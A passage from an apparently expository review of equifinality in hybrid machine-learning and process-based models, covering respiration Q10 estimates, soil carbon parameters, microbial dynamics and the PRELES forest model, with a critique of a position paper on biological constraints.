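2. Subtracting these predictions from the data leaves the part of each that the season doesn't explain, such as a night that is 4 °C warmer than usual for the date.
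3. A regression of the leftover respiration on the leftover temperature gives $Q_{10}$. If respiration on that night is 18% higher than usual, the increase over 10 °C would be about 50%, so $Q_{10}$ is 1.5.
4. With $Q_{10}$ fixed, a network learns the base respiration. It can now receive the temperature too, because it can no longer shift $Q_{10}$.

On the synthetic data, this approached the true value with fewer measurements than joint training did, and dropout hardly affected it.

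Cohrs and colleagues then used real respiration from Neustift, measured at night, when photosynthesis does not mask it. Over 100 random starts, joint training with temperature as an input gave values between 2.5 and 3.5, averaging 2.8. Without temperature, the average was 1.3, and the separate estimate was 1.41. An earlier study across many climates had found 1.41 ± 0.1. That study also removed seasonal effects first, so its agreement supports the value only if removing them was correct.

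The estimate of 1.41 covers only the immediate effect of temperature. It leaves out any effect heat has by drying the site, because the researchers included the dryness of the air among the inputs. A forecast for a warmer climate must also include that indirect effect, which would have to come from the base respiration.

### A hundred runs can agree on the wrong value

None of the 100 runs that used temperature came near the literature value. If that value is right, reporting the range of those runs as the uncertainty would have excluded it.

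Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, measured how much such repeated runs can miss. They used a hybrid model of the global water and carbon cycles whose training data include total evapotranspiration but not the share that plants transpire. Ten copies, trained from different random starts, gave shares within about 0.03 of one another.

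The researchers then trained ten copies with an extra term in the loss, which pushed each copy's average transpiration away from that of its nearest neighbours. The term could move the weights only in directions that, to a first approximation, left the fit to the observations unchanged. The transpiration shares of these copies spanned 0.49, yet every copy fitted the test data better than the worst of the ordinary ones. Where plants and soil return 500 mm of water a year to the air, a span of 0.03 corresponds to 15 mm of transpiration and 0.49 to 245 mm. The full range may be wider, because each copy moved away only from its neighbours. The test covers one model and one hidden quantity.

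### Penalties for complicated explanations

Many false mechanisms are more complicated than the true one. With the wrong $Q_{10}$, for instance, base respiration must depend on temperature as well as season to fit the data. *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalises its encoder for using many inputs or rough curves. The encoder, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, adds up one curve per input, so a reader can plot each input's effect.

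They reused the dataset of Reichstein, Kraft and colleagues but removed the hottest 20% of records from the training data. In a harder version, they also made the base respiration a V-shaped function of the seasonal inputs. All the networks received temperature as an input. The table shows the R² for the harder version.

| Model | Respiration | Base respiration |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.946 | not predicted |
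| Ordinary hybrid, smooth lower limit | 0.948 | −0.27 |
| Ordinary hybrid, ReLU lower limit | 0.961 | 0.95 |
| ScIReN, one layer | 0.651 | −1.23 |
| ScIReN, two layers | 0.961 | 0.99 |

The first hybrid predicted respiration well on a test that included days hotter than any in its training data, but its estimate of base respiration was less accurate than a constant. It differs from the second hybrid only in the function that keeps base respiration from going negative. An ecologist would have no reason to prefer either function, yet the choice largely determined whether the model found the right mechanism.

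The penalties worked here partly because the true relationship was simple and didn't involve temperature. If base respiration depended weakly on temperature, penalizing extra inputs might remove a real effect. The one-layer version also shows the problem with allowing only explanations that are too simple, though its poor fit to respiration would at least alert the researchers.

Another way to favour explicit relationships is to search for a formula instead of training a network. *Semiparametric Inference and Equation Discovery with the Bayesian Machine Scientist* does this for the $Q_{10}$ model, and reports that the search found the correct equations and estimated the parameters more accurately despite equifinality. Giampiccolo and colleagues describe the same problem in systems biology, where parameters stop being identifiable when a network is added to the equations. Modellers in that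 field have mostly added a penalty to the loss function instead.

### Soil carbon and its 21 parameters

Soil models have many more unknowns. The soil module of the Community Land Model, a component of climate models, tracks seven types of carbon at 20 depths and has 21 parameters for how carbon decomposes and moves. In *Biogeochemistry-Informed Neural Network (BINN v1.0) for Improving Accuracy of Model Prediction*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict these parameters for each place from 60 variables describing its climate, soil and vegetation.

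They first tested it on synthetic soils with known parameters. When the network predicted only the five most influential parameters and received the true values of the other 16, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.88 with the truth, and the predicted amounts of carbon were almost perfect. When it predicted all 21, it still recovered the influential parameters well, but its predictions for the others clustered around the middle of their permitted ranges.

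The parameters ended up where they did because the loss penalizes values far from the middle of their ranges. For parameters that barely affect soil carbon, nothing in the data counteracts this penalty. A map of such a parameter would look reasonable but contain almost no information about the soil.

Xu and colleagues therefore grouped the parameters into six processes before interpreting them. On 25,925 real soil profiles from the United States, they compared the results with those of an older method that calibrates each site separately. The two methods gave identical results for one process, because both used the same plant data, and their results for the other five had an average correlation of 0.86. This mainly shows that Xu and colleagues' faster method can replace the older one. Both methods fitted the same soil model to the same kind of measurements, so any error in its equations would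 affect both.

Fan and colleagues used the same soil model with only four unknown parameters. On synthetic data, an ordinary hybrid predicted soil carbon with an R² of 0.996, but its R² for the parameters was only 0.23 and varied greatly between runs. ScIReN, another hybrid, reached 0.999 for carbon and 0.989 for the parameters. On real soils, both hybrids had an R² of about 0.58 for carbon, so accuracy was no basis for trusting one set of parameters over the other.

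### Measuring a second quantity

A second measurement can rule out some false mechanisms. Cohrs and colleagues describe a hybrid model that split the net carbon exchange at flux towers into photosynthesis and respiration differently depending on the random starting values of its network. Other researchers reduced this variation by also training the network to predict fluorescence, a faint glow that plants emit during photosynthesis, from its photosynthesis estimate.

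In the laboratory, researchers can measure the carbon dioxide from a soil sample almost continuously, but not the numbers of active and dormant microbes that produce it. Collart, Gall and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained hybrid modelling to predict microbial dynamics and organic matter turnover*, asked whether ecological rules could make up for the missing measurements. Their network uses 38 traits derived from microbial DNA to predict 13 parameters of a soil model. The loss penalises breaking any of 14 rules. For example, the active microbes must peak between 15 and 48 hours after a dose of sugar, and microbes must reactivate faster than they become dormant.

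They simulated 973 soils for a week after such a dose. The table compares their model with one that had no rules and one trained on all six quantities in the soil model. The parameter error is calculated with each parameter's permitted range scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Error in carbon dioxide | Error in hidden quantities | Parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.0356 | 0.063 | 0.33 |
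| With rules | 0.0355 | 0.021 | 0.23 |
| Trained on all six quantities | 0.0352 | 0.016 | 0.25 |

The models with and without rules had practically equal errors in carbon dioxide, but the model without rules predicted that dormant microbes die off quickly, which is unrealistic because dormancy exists to reduce losses. Adding the rules removed most of the error in the hidden quantities.

Even training on every quantity in the model left a parameter error of 0.25. If this figure is an average over the parameters, and the true values are spread fairly evenly across their ranges, always guessing the middle of each range would give about the same error.

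The test also favored the rules, because Collart and colleagues kept only simulated soils that obeyed them. When they tested the model, without retraining it, on new data in which two rules were slightly different, its errors hardly changed. A larger change raised the parameter error to 0.30. On real European soils, the models with and without the rules both closely fitted 15 hours of carbon dioxide measurements, but the model with the rules broke those rules far less often. Nobody had measured the hidden quantities in those soils, so the trial can't show whether the rules led to the right mechanism.

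### Five ways to use a forest model

False mechanisms would matter less if hybrids still predicted well in new places. Wesselkamp, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Informed Neural Networks*, compared five ways of combining a network with PRELES, a process-based model that predicts how much carbon a forest takes up through photosynthesis:

- *Bias correction* gives the network only PRELES's outputs, which it learns to correct.
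- *Parallel physics* trains the network on weather and light to predict the error that PRELES makes.
- *Physics regularisation* adds a penalty for departing from PRELES's predictions.
- *Domain adaptation* is pre-training on PRELES simulations.
- *Physics embedding* uses one network to set PRELES's parameters and another to correct its output. Unlike the grapevine hybrid, it uses one set of parameters for the whole period instead of a new set each day.

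The researchers tested all five on the year 2008 in Hyytiälä, a forest in Finland, after training them on data from either every day or one day a week. They compared the five with a calibrated PRELES and a plain neural network.

When the models were trained on other years at Hyytiälä, parallel physics was the most accurate method and the only one to beat the plain network. Bias correction was less accurate than PRELES. When the models were trained on 2005 and 2008 data from four other forests, bias correction and physics embedding had the lowest errors. The plain network overestimated carbon uptake, a steady error of the kind that a simple correction of PRELES can avoid.

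In the hardest test, the models trained only on 2005 data from the four other forests. Physics embedding was the most accurate and did about as well with weekly data as with daily, while PRELES, the plain network and bias correction clearly got worse with weekly data. But the advantage of the combined models was small, and the error bars overlapped.

The best method therefore depended on how far the test was from the training data, with looser combinations of PRELES and the networks doing best close to it and tighter ones further away. But all the tests used one year at one forest, Hyytiälä, where PRELES was developed. The forest was new to the networks in the second and third tests, but the equations in PRELES had been designed with it in mind, which favours the methods that rely on PRELES most.

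Wesselkamp and colleagues also ran a small simulation of predators and prey, giving the models the number of prey at only nine time points. Parallel physics beat a plain neural network in every setting but never beat the process model on its own, even when that model used the wrong equation for how fast predators eat.

They suggest using the networks to find processes that PRELES misses, by plotting how each model responds to one input at a time. In the first test, for example, the combined models responded more strongly to light than PRELES did. But light, temperature and season change together in a forest, so such a curve can be as misleading as a learned $Q_{10}$, and a field experiment is still needed to confirm what it suggests.

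### Is biology too uncertain to supply constraints?

Martinelli (2025), in *Position*, argues that methods built for physics don't suit biology as they stand. They work best when scientists know the governing equations, can observe nearly everything and have clean data on a few variables. Biological knowledge is scattered and often qualitative, and one database may list an interaction between two molecules that another omits. Individuals can differ in which processes operate and how fast. Many important quantities can't be measured, and a cellular network can have hundreds of interacting parts. Since even slightly wrong equations break the theoretical guarantees of physics-informed learning, Martinelli proposes methods that treat biological knowledge as uncertain and specific to its context.

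The respiration results support part of this. The equation is only a convenient description, and the value of $Q_{10}$ depends on which effects of warmth the researcher counts. But equifinality isn't unique to biology. The network described earlier, which predicted planetary orbits from a nonsensical force, failed in a field where the law is known exactly. The outcome of the soil and respiration tests depended on whether the measurements and the restrictions on the model ruled out all but one explanation.

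Uncertain knowledge can also be useful when stated loosely. Collart and colleagues' rules give ranges and orderings, and they still helped when two of them were slightly wrong. Some biological rules are as firm as physical ones, such as the order of a vine's growth stages. Martinelli's examples come mostly from molecules in cells, where researchers may not know which parts interact. PRELES is far simpler, and it still improved predictions at a new forest.

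Martinelli prioritizes quantifying uncertainty, which is sensible but difficult. Ten ordinary runs of the water and carbon model covered less than a tenth of the range that Gikalo and colleagues found by searching for it. Martinelli also expects language models to supply biological knowledge from the literature, but the paper includes no experiment to test this.

The paper's criticism of benchmarks is easier to check. Only 12 of the 63 systems of equations in ODEBench, a standard collection, have three or four variables, and only two of those 12 come from biology. The synthetic tests of respiration and soil carbon partly fill this gap, but their data came from the same equations that the hybrids contained. In the predator–prey test, Wesselkamp and colleagues gave the model a wrong equation, but scored only its predictions of prey numbers, not its parameters.
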